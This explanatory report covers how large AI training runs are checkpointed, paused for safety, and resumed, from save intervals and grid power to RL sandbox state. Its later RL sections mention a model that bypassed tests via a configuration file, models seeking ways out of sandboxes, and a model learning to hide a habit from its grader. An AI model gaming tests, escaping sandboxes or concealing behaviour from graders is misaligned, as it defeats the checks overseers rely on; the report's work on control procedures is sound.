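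| Time each save blocks training | Best interval (Young) | Best interval (Daly) | Time lost at Young's interval | Average work lost in an abrupt stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 1.4% | 1.2 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.1% | 2.6 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 13 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 7.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| 770 seconds | 66 minutes | 57 minutes | 39% | 33 minutes |

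John Daly refined the rule in 2006 to allow for complications that Young left out, such as a failure during a save or while the run is repeating lost work. The refinement hardly changes the interval when saves are short. It matters in the last row, where a save takes a large fraction of the time between failures and Young's approximation becomes inaccurate.

The formula also gives a rough check on published results. Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs stopped every 2.6 hours and still achieved at least 95% effective training time. Even if saving and repeated work had caused all of the lost time, each save could have blocked training for at most about 12 seconds. At 100,000 GPUs, with a stop every 18 minutes and 30-second saves, saving and repeated work would take up about 24% of the run even at the best interval of just over four minutes.

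When saves run in the background and barely delay training, following the rule would mean saving almost constantly, so storage speed limits how often the program can save. GoCkpt, for instance, does not start a new checkpoint until it has finished writing the last one. Engineers also adjust the interval as they learn how a run behaves. Reflection's team changed it before the last fifth of Beam's pretraining, as one of several fixes that together raised effective training time from 73% to 92%.

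### Saving before a deliberate stop

To stop cleanly before a pause, the training program finishes its current step, saves a full checkpoint, waits until every part of it has reached storage, and then exits. This adds the time of one save, which is seconds or minutes on a well-built system.

Fire-Flyer's scheduling software routinely pauses jobs when it needs their machines for something else. A job receives a request to stop, saves its weights and optimizer state, signals to the cluster that it is ready, and later continues from the checkpoint. The RLOps survey describes a similar system, WeChat-YATT, which tries to make an extra save when online services need its GPUs back. If the run loses the GPUs before that save is complete, it resumes from its last regular checkpoint.

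When saves run in the background, an operator can easily stop a run too early, because the training program may continue as if a save were finished while another program is still writing it. TierCheck deals with this by having the program on each GPU leave a marker when its part of the checkpoint has reached remote storage. A coordinating program checks all the markers and then publishes a final one, and recovery ignores any checkpoint in remote storage that lacks it. An operator should wait for an equivalent signal before shutting down the machines.

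An abrupt stop loses half a save interval of progress on average. If the machines also lose their memory, the loss grows by the time the last background save needed to reach storage. With 30-second blocking saves and the best interval, the average loss is six and a half minutes, or about 1,800 GPU-hours on a cluster the size of Llama 3's. That is about 0.03% of a two-week pause, so lost progress is a poor reason to delay stopping a model that is doing something dangerous in training. A run that saves only every few hours, as the run on 504 GPUs apparently did, would lose more.

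### Keeping a checkpoint for weeks

Storage is a minor expense. At $100 per terabyte per month, a deliberately high assumption for ordinary cloud storage, one 4.9 TB checkpoint would cost about $490 a month, and three copies in separate places would cost less than $1,500. If a GPU costs even $1 an hour, 16,384 idle GPUs cost that much in about six minutes. For a developer with its own storage, the space may be negligible. Fire-Flyer's 180 storage servers hold about 22,000 TB, with every file stored twice, and this checkpoint would fill about 0.02% of that.

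Training programs usually delete old checkpoints automatically because keeping them all would take too much storage. A run that saved 4.9 TB every 13 minutes for 54 days would produce about 29,000 TB, more than Fire-Flyer can hold. In a test with a 20-billion-weight model, TierCheck's storage use returned to the size of one full checkpoint after each round of deletion.

Before a pause, an operator should exempt the final checkpoint from this deletion, along with several earlier ones in case the final one is already damaged, as it can be after a loss spike. Ten extra checkpoints of this size would take up 49 TB and, at the same assumed price, cost less than $5,000 a month.

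## Stopping a run on purpose and starting it again

An operator can pause a run by bringing it to an orderly halt or by killing the job. Either way, the run can resume later from a checkpoint. The methods differ in how much the operator can check beforehand, and sometimes in how abruptly the site's electricity use falls.

### An orderly stop

Before stopping a run, the operator has to switch off any software that would restart it. Systems such as ByteDance's ByteRobust are designed to restart a stopped job within minutes, and they could treat a deliberate halt as a failure.

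The training program then finishes its current step, saves a full checkpoint and waits until all of it has reached shared storage. Stopping partway through a step is risky because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a halt while the optimizer is overwriting the old weights can leave some updated and others not.

The operator should then test that the checkpoint loads. Engineers seldom need this test in ordinary training, because the next failure will force them to reload the files within hours. In a pause, the next load may come weeks later, when nobody can make a fresh copy. The most realistic test restarts the whole job from the saved files on the same GPUs and measures the loss on a fixed passage of text, which should match a value recorded before the stop. An operator who needs the GPUs quickly can test on fewer of them. The 4.9 TB state of the largest Llama 3 model would fit in the combined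 memory of 128 GPUs with 80 GB each. This smaller test shows that the files are complete, but not that the job will still start on the original arrangement of thousands of GPUs.

Before releasing the machines, the engineers should archive the software and record the settings, the driver and firmware versions, and the servers used. In the final stage, the scheduler ends the programs and closes their connections. Lao and colleagues, using figures from a large cloud provider, put this stage at about half a minute for a job on 8,192 GPUs. With fast storage, the whole sequence should take roughly 15 minutes.

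### Cutting the job off

Killing a job usually loses only minutes of progress. A bigger worry is that the checkpoint hasn't been tested, so damage may go unnoticed until someone tries to resume. If a model is doing something dangerous, it makes sense to kill the job first and then test the checkpoint on a few isolated machines.

The stop command has to reach every machine, because if it ends the programs on only some GPUs, the rest wait for them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in their paper on *FFTrainer*, a system for faster recovery, that NVIDIA's communication library waits ten minutes by default before timing out. During that time, a pretraining job makes no progress but still occupies the machines. Operators should not try to save the newest weights from GPU memory after an abrupt stop, because the optimizer may have been halfway through an update.

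### What a stop does to the power supply

A GPU uses far more electricity when it is calculating than when it is waiting. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply for training servers, reports a near-instant 80% drop in power draw for NVIDIA's H100. In synchronous training, this drop happens on all the GPUs together, so the whole site's demand falls at once. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site that runs 83,000 GPUs on 150 megawatts (MW). If the GPUs used half of that power and their demand fell by 80%, the site's demand would fall by about 60 MW almost immediately.

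An electricity grid has to match supply to demand continuously. Generators speed up when demand falls suddenly, leaving the grid with surplus energy, and slow down when demand jumps. NVIDIA says that other plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a jump. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) warns that abrupt changes at the start or end of a job can push the grid's frequency so low that it automatically disconnects customers, so resuming a run needs as much care as stopping one.

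A running job already causes swings of this kind, because GPUs use much less power while they exchange gradients than while they calculate, and this cycle repeats every step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, puts these swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts. Its main concern is that if the swings repeat at a frequency at which a turbine shaft or a long power line naturally vibrates, the vibration can build up until something breaks. A deliberate stop ends this risk because demand falls only once. But demand does not recover a second later, as it does within a step, so equipment that fills short dips may run out of stored energy.

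Some utilities therefore limit how fast a customer's demand may rise or fall, in megawatts per second. If a utility allowed 1 MW per second, a 60 MW fall would have to take at least a minute. Choukse and colleagues examine several ways to keep within such limits:

- NVIDIA's GB200 systems have power-smoothing settings in the GPUs themselves. The operator chooses how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum level during a job, and a stop delay, which is how long an idle GPU stays at that minimum before its power starts to fall.
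- Software can give GPUs filler calculations whenever their real work drops off. Microsoft's version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%. At the end of a job, the filler can shrink gradually or stop on one group of GPUs after another.
- Batteries or similar storage in each rack of servers can absorb and release energy. This wastes the least power, but storage large enough for a full start or stop would be expensive and would seldom be used.

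The engineers recommend GPU settings or filler software to smooth starts and stops, and rack storage to smooth the swings within each step. Smoothing uses extra energy, adding 10.5% to a job's total in a simulation that held GPUs at 90% of their rated power. The GB200 feature also wears out with use, and sources disagree somewhat about how long it lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable against a typical five years for a GPU, while Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives one to two years. Oracle was explaining why it had built its own software instead, so it had a reason to stress the drawback.

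When someone kills a job, the GB200 settings can still control the drop in power, because they belong to the GPU's own power controller. Filler software runs beside the training program, so a command that ends every process on a machine would end both. An operator who relies on software smoothing should therefore shut down the servers in groups, even in an emergency, unless the delay is dangerous.

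The utility should also know about a long pause in advance. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual electricity use every 5 to 15 minutes, and a large difference can lead to financial penalties.

### Orders to cut power

Some large sites must already be able to cut their power use when the grid is short of electricity. Texas has gone furthest in writing this into law. Senate Bill 6, passed in May 2025, applies to the area run by the grid operator ERCOT, which covers most of the state. Utilities must install the equipment needed to cut off most customers that connect to high-voltage lines after 2025 during emergency blackouts. In a shortage, ERCOT can also require large sites with substantial backup generators to run them or reduce demand. A separate scheme pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce demand at 24 hours' notice and keep it down until the emergency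 ends.

A Texas case in July 2026 set a much shorter deadline. Utility Dive reports that the state's Public Utility Commission approved a 260 MW AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it can cut its full load within 30 minutes, without payment. The law firm White & Case adds that the grid operator, ERCOT, must give an hour's notice "when practicable". A run can be stopped in an orderly way within either period if the storage is fast. The order applies to power from the grid, so a site with enough generators of its own could keep training.

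The commission is also concerned about data centres that disconnect from the grid without being asked to. On 9 July 2026 it voted unanimously for ride-through rules, which deal with whether a site stays connected through a brief disturbance. The rules aim to prevent cascading blackouts, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026).

PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, wanted the authority to disconnect new large customers first if they had not arranged extra supply. Federal regulators rejected that part of its plan in October 2026 and left the order of disconnection to the states, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

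Using less electricity may not reduce the bill in proportion. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes a standard contract for large customers that the Texas commission's staff proposed in November 2026. The contract would base the minimum charge on the customer's contracted peak demand, so the customer would still owe it if the site stood idle for weeks.

### How long a restart takes

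Lao and colleagues give one of the clearest published breakdowns of restart time. Their figures are averages for production jobs on 8,192 GPUs at the cloud provider they consulted, and exclude the time needed to find a fault.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and cleanup | End the old programs and close their connections | 0.52 |
| Rescheduling | Remove faulty servers, choose replacements, prepare their software | 1.50 |
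| Loading | Read the weights and optimizer state from storage | 1.56 |
| Connecting | Set up communication between the groups of GPUs | 1.09 |
| Warm-up | Reserve GPU memory, compile programs, start the data supply | 1.80 |
| Total | | 6.47 |

A restart of this length uses about 880 GPU-hours. After a pause, the cleanup has already happened, so the remaining stages would take about six minutes if the machines were ready and the software unchanged. Loading time is most likely to vary because it depends on the storage and the model's size.

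Other reported times are much longer. Zhao and colleagues describe a sequence in which each machine downloads its software, installs whatever is missing, connects to the others and then loads the model. They cite a figure of about 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, just for connecting 2,048 GPUs. That is fifteen times as long as in the table, for a quarter as many GPUs. The figure comes from ByteDance's 2024 paper on MegaScale, whose engineers then reduced the time to less than 5 seconds by rewriting the way the machines found one another. A developer with a well-tuned system can therefore expect a restart to take a few minutes, but one using standard software on a large cluster should measure the time before promising a date.

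FFTrainer reduced recovery time on 128 GPUs from about 1,000 seconds to 29. It keeps the software ready on every machine, connects the machines with a simpler communication library, and loads the model while the connections are still forming. These three changes would also help after a pause, but the copies of the training state that FFTrainer keeps in neighbouring machines' memory would not.

### Recovering without a full restart

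Newer methods try to avoid restarting healthy machines. TrainMover, built by Lao and colleagues, prepares a replacement server while training continues. The replacement runs a trial training step on its own, using recorded data in place of messages from the other machines, so the slow first-time setup is finished before it joins. For planned maintenance, the departing server copies its current state directly to the replacement. In tests on 1,024 GPUs, training stopped for around 20 seconds. Such a system lets operators service machines with only a brief interruption, but it can't speed up the restart of a run that has stopped completely, because the replacement needs a running job to join.

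Leto, from Kim and colleagues, handles failures that leave the hardware usable, such as a temporary network fault. A separate program on each server keeps the weights and running averages in memory, so they survive when the training program crashes. Another program, waiting on the same GPU and already connected to its counterparts on the other machines, then takes over. Leto also divides each update of the weights into small pieces and records which are complete. If a crash interrupts the update, the new program continues from the last complete piece instead of repeating the step.

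In tests of Leto on clusters of up to 72 GPUs, the researchers caused a failure every ten minutes. Leto recovered between 3.6 and 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint system they tested. They also report more than 95% productive time on 131,072 GPUs, but that figure comes from a simulation, and a real cluster of that size could have problems that didn't appear in the smaller tests.

Leto's design might also allow short pauses, though Kim and colleagues did not test this. If people needed an hour to investigate an alarm, the training program could stop while the weights stayed in GPU memory, and the run could then continue without loading anything. The GPUs would be tied up for that hour. For a pause of weeks, the developer would have to keep the entire cluster idle to save a restart of a few minutes, and a power cut would still destroy the state. *MoFa* sorts restarts into those that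 restart a few programs, replace a few machines or reschedule the whole job. A long pause in which the developer gives up its GPUs needs the last kind.

### What changes after weeks

These restart times come from jobs that had stopped minutes earlier and kept nearly all their machines. After a pause of several weeks, more will have changed around the job. Some of the effects are supported by direct evidence, and others are reasonable guesses.

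The run will probably restart on different machines. Lao and colleagues report that operators of shared clusters often move jobs, either to make room for urgent work or to bring a job's servers closer together on the network. Swapping a few servers is routine, but replacing all of them after a pause of weeks is less well documented. The Salamandra run came close to a full replacement, since its jobs ran on whatever servers were free.

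The developer may also get back fewer or more GPUs than before. Lao and colleagues explain that this can hurt a tuned run because engineers divide the model among the GPUs to balance memory and calculation for one cluster size. A different division can slow the run, leave GPUs idle or make the program run out of memory. The Salamandra run nevertheless continued through changes in the number of GPUs.

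A run can restart on a smaller cluster without changing the mathematics of training. Suppose 16 copies of the model each process 256 passages per step, for a total of 4,096. With only eight copies, each can process two batches of 256 before the copies exchange gradients. The update is then the same apart from rounding, and each step takes about twice as long. If the engineers instead let the total fall to 2,048, each update uses less text and the gradients become noisier, so they may also need to adjust the learning rate.

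Small software changes during a run are well documented. Lao and colleagues note that security patches and repairs can't wait for a run that lasts months, so engineers make them during the run, often with a reboot. Meta's 2022 paper on OPT-175B reports that its team switched to a newer version of its training library mid-run, which improved the speed. Changes can also cause failures, as they did at ByteDance. After a pause, several weeks of changes may take effect at once, which would make it harder to find the one that caused a failure. An archived copy of the training software helps, but drivers and firmware are installed on the machines, and another team may have upgraded them.

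Engineers would probably have to find faulty parts again after a restart, though nobody seems to have measured this. Over weeks of training, a team discovers which few servers give trouble and removes them, as Meta's engineers did. If the run resumes on machines it has never used, some may have faults that smaller jobs did not reveal. Slow machines are a related problem, since they hold back the others. Lao and colleagues cite a ByteDance finding that lagging machines made 42.5% of training jobs at least 10% slower.

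Reflection's Beam run had an effective training time of 73% before its engineers improved it. If a resumed run fell from 92% to that level, it would lose about four and a half hours of training a day. Engineers can avoid some of this loss by running a test job on the assembled machines for a day or two before the planned restart, but those GPUs can't be used for anything else during the test.

The effect of staff moving to other projects is also an inference. Engineers don't always write down why a setting is unusual or what an odd error message usually means. A developer planning a long pause could ask for a logbook like those of the OPT and BLOOM teams and keep a few of the original engineers available.

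### Is it still the same run?

Kim and colleagues define exact recovery strictly. The weights and loss after every step must match those of a run that never failed, given the same starting weights, settings, data and random numbers, and hardware that always produces the same result for the same calculation. The hardware condition is the hard one to meet on a large cluster.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits than this in some calculations and about as few in others, and they add long lists of numbers, so the order affects the last digits. That order can depend on the number of GPUs,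 how the network combines their gradients and the software version.

A tiny difference carries forward from step to step and can grow. After thousands of steps, two runs that began identically may have noticeably different weights and still perform equally well. Kim and colleagues warn, however, that small disturbances can steer training to a different result without anyone noticing. Harmless rounding and a faulty chip can look much the same in the first few steps. ByteDance's engineers expect an exact match when they repeat a few steps with new code, so a mismatch is a useful warning if the machines are unchanged, but it may not indicate a problem if they are different.

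The order of the data is easier to control, but a change in the number of GPUs can disrupt it. For example, if 16 groups of GPUs take documents in turn and each has read 1,000, the run has used 16,000. If the checkpoint records only that each group is at position 1,000, and the run resumes with eight groups, the program will count only 8,000 documents as used and read the other 8,000 again. The checkpoint should therefore record the total number of documents used.

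Developers have long continued runs after changes much larger than rounding differences. OpenAI's 2019 paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes OpenAI Five, a system trained over ten months to play a team video game. Whenever the researchers enlarged the model or the game's publisher changed the rules, they adapted the existing weights in a process they called surgery, then continued training. They did this more than twenty times, and estimated that the project would have taken 40 months if they had started again after each major change.

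The researchers later trained a second model from scratch under the final conditions. Training took two months, and the new model won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. This suggests that a run can continue through many changes and still produce a worse model than a fresh run would. It doesn't prove that the repeated changes damaged the first model, since the second had better settings from the beginning. The OPT team also made changes during training. When training became unstable, they lowered the learning rate and continued from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but switched back when progress stalled.

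A restarted run needs to match the original run's numbers exactly if an engineer is using it to look for a bug, but a company that just wants the finished model can accept small differences, as long as they do not come from a mistake in the restart.

### Checks after a restart

Before resuming training, the engineers can load the checkpoint and measure the loss on the same fixed text as before the pause. The two losses should agree to several decimal places, and a clear difference suggests that the weights were damaged or loaded wrongly. This check would miss a lost optimizer state, because the loss on a given text depends only on the weights.

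To catch that, they can replay some steps, as ByteDance's engineers do, starting from a checkpoint saved perhaps 100 steps before the pause, and compare the loss with the original log. Missing running averages, a wrong learning rate or a mistake in the data order should show up as a gap between the two loss curves. The developer needs to have kept the earlier checkpoint and a log of the loss at every step, which is another reason to plan before stopping.

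After that the run can continue from its final checkpoint while engineers watch the loss. It varies from step to step because the text varies, so they should compare averages. If s is the typical size of that variation and they average n steps before the pause and n steps after it, the difference between the two averages will usually be within about twice:

s × √(2 ÷ n)

With s = 0.02 and n = 100, this is about 0.003, so a rise of 0.002 could be chance, but a rise of 0.01 would be a warning. The loss of a healthy run also falls slightly over those steps, which makes a rise more suspicious. Loss can also be high for harmless reasons, such as a batch of unusually difficult text. The replayed steps help to rule that out because they use text the run has already seen.

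Engineers should also compare gradient sizes and the time per step with the old log. If the loss is normal but each step takes 15% longer, the likely cause is a slow machine or a poor division of the model across machines. Over the following days, they can rerun the performance tests they used before the pause and see whether the scores follow the earlier trend.

If the developer changed the training setup during the pause, it helps to restart the run with the old settings first and check that it matches the original log. The engineers can then introduce the changes one at a time, saving a checkpoint before each, so that any new problem has fewer possible causes.

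## Pausing reinforcement learning

In pretraining, one checkpoint holds the whole state of the run, but an RL run consists of several systems working at once, and the trainer's checkpoint covers only one of them. The pauses of 2026 mainly concerned RL, so judging them requires knowing what a halt can interrupt besides the trainer.

### The parts of an RL run

The trainer is the group of GPUs that updates the weights, much as in pretraining. A second group, the model servers, runs a copy of the model to produce attempts at tasks. Each attempt usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated simulated computer that holds the files and programs for one task. A grader scores the result. After each update, the trainer sends the new weights to the servers, so later attempts use the updated model.

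*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Amazon when a model learns to repair software. A worker program takes a task and requests a sandbox. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. When the model stops, the worker copies its code changes into a fresh sandbox, where tests produce the score. In two weeks, 122 training runs used 3.1 million sandboxes, although most runs had 16 GPUs, half for the trainer and half for the servers. The sandboxes ran on ordinary machines without GPUs.

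Some systems alternate between producing attempts and training on them, while others do both at once. In the open framework that *Orchard* (2026) describes, the servers start the next round of attempts while the trainer is still learning from the last one. This overlap keeps the GPUs busy, but some work is always in progress. In an alternating system, the operator can stop just after an update and lose no attempts, but may have to wait a while for that update. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* that one RL step can last minutes or even hours, whereas a pretraining step takes seconds.

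### What a halt can lose

| Part | State at risk | How to keep it | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Weights, optimizer state, step count | Save a checkpoint after every step | The run repeats steps and their attempts |
| Model servers | Text of unfinished attempts | Log the text as the model writes it | The model starts those attempts again |
| Sandboxes | Edited files, running programs | Freeze them or save snapshots | Attempts start again, even if their text survives |
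| Graders | Tests in progress | Save the work that awaits grading | The run redoes the work, then the tests |
| Queue | Scored attempts that the trainer has not used | Write them to storage | The run redoes them |

A halt can also leave finished attempts unused. Yan and colleagues use a common method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the trainer compares each score with the group's average. The trainer can't use any attempt until the group is complete, so a finished attempt may go unused for a long time while a slower one runs.

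The serving copy and the training copy of the model also have to agree. For each word in an attempt, many RL algorithms calculate:

ratio = probability in the training copy ÷ probability that the server recorded

The ratio corrects for changes in the model since it made the attempt, so it should be 1 if both copies have the same weights. If the server recorded a probability of 0.50 for a word and the trainer calculates 0.40, the ratio is 0.8, and the algorithm responds as if training had already made that word less likely. Servers and trainers usually run different programs, and a mismatch between them can produce the same ratio even when the weights are identical, in which case the model learns from an error. LMSYS's *Bringing DeepSeek-V4 Flash RL Training to AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs with Miles* (2026) treats close agreement between server and trainer as a requirement for RL.

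After a pause, both copies should load the same version of the weights. If engineers upgraded either program in the meantime, they can run some saved attempts through both and compare the probabilities each one computes.

### Saving the trainer's state

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, shrink the trainer's checkpoints by saving only the layers of the model that have changed noticeably. After each step, their program calculates for every layer:

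change = average size of the weight updates ÷ average size of the weights

The program adds this to a running total for the layer. When the total passes 0.001, the program saves that layer's weights and optimizer averages and resets the total to zero. It also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. To recover, it loads the newest copy of each layer. These copies come from different steps, so the recovered model is a combination that never existed during training. The run continues from the point of failure without repeating any steps.

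The researchers tested LayerCheck on one server with eight GPUs, using models of one to seven billion weights, and only simulated a higher rate of failures. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, not RL. In a deliberately harsh test that saved a checkpoint at every step, the largest model's checkpoints took up 1.2 TB in total, compared with 19 TB for LowDiff, a rival system that saves compressed changes, and 180 TB for full checkpoints. The biggest reduction relative to LowDiff was for the middle-sized model, whose checkpoints were 22.6 times smaller. Training was up to 1.31 times as fast as with LowDiff.

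For the largest model, recovery took 10 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for LowDiff, not counting the time to assemble the state. After three simulated failures, the final loss was within 0.54% of that of an uninterrupted run.

These savings would matter less in RL because the steps are long. Chen and colleagues report that a full save delays the trainer by at most five seconds, which is under 1% of a ten-minute step. Mixing old and new layers might also matter more in RL. In the largest model, the saved layers were on average 106 steps old, which would be almost 18 hours of training at ten minutes a step. LayerCheck may still suit long runs on slow storage, but an operator planning a pause has time to save everything.

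Chen and colleagues recommend a full save after every RL step, partly to keep the trainer's copy of the model in agreement with the servers' copy. Otherwise, a trainer that recovers from a failure may have older weights than the servers, and the run then has to go back to the last saved step and generate its attempts again.

RobustRL restarts only the part that failed. If a trainer machine breaks, the servers continue their attempts, and some of them can take over the trainer's work. In its developers' tests on 256 GPUs, with a trainer failure in about one step in ten, RobustRL achieved more than 80% effective training time, against 60% for ByteDance's ByteRobust, which restarts the whole job. A deliberate pause stops every part, so most of this advantage disappears, but RobustRL's full save after each step remains useful.

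### Saving unfinished attempts

DeepSeek's scheduler routinely interrupts jobs, so the company's engineers had to solve this problem for everyday use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on one of the company's model families, describes servers that log every token as the model produces it. When the scheduler interrupts a job, the servers also save their cache, which holds intermediate calculations on the text so far. After a hardware failure, they rebuild the cache by reprocessing the logged text.

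Restarting unfinished attempts from scratch would bias the training. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the interrupted ones are disproportionately long. Some of their replacements will be short, and over many interruptions the model learns to give shorter answers.

A text log is not enough when the model has been working in a sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's sandbox system, which runs on separate machines and so survives the loss of the GPUs. In earlier versions, the program that managed each attempt ran beside the model servers and was lost with them. The system recovered by replaying the log of commands with their recorded results, so no command ran twice. That program now runs on the sandbox machines, and new GPUs reconnect to it.

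When a job loses its GPUs, the training software sends a pause command to all the job's sandboxes. DSec freezes the programs in ordinary sandboxes and frees most of their memory. It saves virtual machines as snapshots before shutting them down. A paused sandbox resumes automatically when it receives its next request. Huang and colleagues did not measure how reliably this works. Gaps in GPU supply are also usually much shorter than a safety pause. After several weeks, frozen programs might resume with expired passwords, closed connections and a clock that has jumped forward.

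The saved text, files and programs must also come from the same moment. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a failure interrupts a command, it may be unclear whether the command took effect. Repeating a command that adds a line to a file, for example, could add the line twice. The paper's system saves the sandbox between commands, mostly while the sandbox is idle and the model is writing its next command.

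The researchers made sandboxes fail at random, with a 1% chance at each command. Generating attempts took 48.7% longer when the affected attempts were restarted from the beginning, and 1.5% longer when they were restored with Belayer. The researchers used at most 32 GPUs and models with up to 32 billion weights. Belayer cannot restore anything outside the sandbox, such as a database on another server, so attempts that use outside services may have to start again.

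Redoing attempts is simpler. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, gives each attempt its own virtual machine, which starts within seconds from a snapshot of the prepared task and is destroyed when the attempt ends. After a halt, developers could start new machines from the same snapshots, and the model would redo its part of the work.

In a safety pause, the operator has to stop the sandboxes as well as the GPUs, because programs the model has already started can keep running without it. DSec's sandboxes are designed to outlive the training job. Amazon's cluster software deletes leftover sandboxes once the trainer has gone, but in one stress test 5,904 survived until this cleanup. Investigators may also want frozen copies as evidence of what the model did. Sandbox systems often delete idle sandboxes automatically, after 300 seconds in one of DeepSeek's example requests,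 so an operator who wants to keep them has to lift the time limit first.

### An abrupt stop and an orderly one compared

Suppose an RL run keeps 32,000 attempts going at once, the largest number of sandboxes that Huang and colleagues report for one job. Assume that 90% of attempts take 20 minutes and 10% take two hours, for an average of 30 minutes. These lengths are roughly similar to the lifetimes of DeepSeek's sandboxes, which have medians of 15 to 17 minutes, with 1% lasting more than three hours. Assume also that each serving GPU handles 16 attempts, so 2,000 GPUs serve the model, and that the trainer uses another 2,000.

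Only a tenth of the attempts are long, but they make up 40% of those running at any moment, because each lasts six times as long as a short one. The running attempts are half finished on average and have taken 30 minutes so far. If the operator kills the run without saving them, the work lost is:

32,000 attempts × 0.5 hours ÷ 16 attempts per GPU = 1,000 GPU-hours

The operator could instead drain the run by starting no new attempts and letting the current ones finish. The table includes only the serving GPUs.

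| Way of stopping | Time until the GPUs stop | Attempts lost | Work lost (GPU-hours) | Idle while waiting (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the run, nothing saved | under a minute | 32,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wait 20 minutes, then kill it | 20 minutes | 10,700, all long | 780 | 220 |
| Let every attempt finish | 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Kill it, with text logged and sandboxes frozen | under a minute | 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

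A full drain wastes three times as much GPU time as killing the run, because the servers are used less and less while the last long attempts finish. The operator could reduce the waste by moving those attempts onto fewer GPUs and releasing the rest. As in pretraining, though, the 1,000 GPU-hours of lost work are tiny compared with the 1.3 million that 4,000 GPUs would otherwise have run during a two-week halt.

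More importantly, a drain lets the model keep acting for two more hours, which is unacceptable if its actions are the reason for the halt. OpenAI now has a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is too short for a drain, so attempts survive such a stop only if they were logged as they ran.

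Killing the run also produces the bias towards short answers, but a single stop hardly matters. About 12,800 of the running attempts are long. If length varies by chance from one try to the next, only about 3,200 of their replacements will be long, so the trainer receives about 9,600 fewer long attempts than it should. The run produces about 1.5 million attempts a day, so the shortfall becomes serious only if interruptions are frequent.

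Saving every sandbox might not be worth the storage. With 4 GB of memory each, 32,000 sandboxes would need up to 128 TB, about 26 times the size of the largest Llama 3 model's checkpoint. For a pause of weeks, it may be simpler to keep the trainer's checkpoint and the scored attempts, and redo the rest.

### Old weights, new conditions

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's summer halt, the company restored a more limited way for models to run code and assessed each workload before letting it continue. Many workloads had to wait until engineers had moved and upgraded their environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company built an offline version of its training environment and then resumed frontier training. A run resumed this way keeps its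 old weights but learns from different experience.

Correct work can receive a different score under new conditions. Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to 500 software tasks, all of which should pass. The verdicts on 15 of them changed with the execution conditions, in 11 cases when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. A test might fail, for example, because it tries to download a file.

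Under GRPO, three per cent would often be harmless apart from the wasted computing, because when every attempt at a task fails, they all match the group's average and the model learns nothing from them. But if one attempt passes by cheating, it scores above the group's average and the trainer reinforces the cheating. This is a realistic worry, since an earlier model at Amazon had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests.

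Before training, Amazon's engineers check that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty solution fails. They rejected two tasks because the empty solution passed. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task and no GPUs, so a developer with 10,000 tasks could repeat it after every environment change using at most 1,400 sandbox-hours each time.

The model's habits may also no longer suit the new environment. A model that has learned to install missing software from the internet will waste commands when the connection is gone, and its average score will probably fall at first. Engineers could mistake this fall for a sign of a damaged checkpoint. In pretraining they can check the restart under the old settings first, but after a safety pause they may be unable to use the old environment again. They could instead use the new environment to grade attempts saved before the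 pause, which would show how much the grading has changed. They could then have the restored model make new attempts without training on them, to get a baseline for the resumed run.

The optimizer also carries over some history. With Adam's usual settings, the average of squared gradients still has about 37% of its old content after 1,000 steps, or about a week of training at ten minutes a step. This mostly affects the size of updates, so it is unlikely to do much harm, but engineers may want to lower the learning rate temporarily if the new gradients are much larger.

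### When the latest checkpoint is unwanted

Sometimes the problem is something the model has learned, such as cheating on tests or looking for ways out of its sandbox. Even a perfect restart would preserve this habit, because it is in the weights. The developer can continue from the latest checkpoint and try to train the habit away, although the model might only learn to hide it from the grader. Or the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and lose all the training since then.

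To choose an earlier checkpoint to return to, engineers need to know when the habit began, but unlike a loss spike, a habit may not appear on any graph. If the developer kept one checkpoint a day for 32 days and the habit persisted once it had appeared, engineers could find the first bad checkpoint in five tests, starting with the middle one and halving the range after each test. At about 15 TB each, roughly the size of Reflection's RL checkpoint for Beam, the 32 checkpoints would need 480 TB, or about 2% of the storage on DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster.

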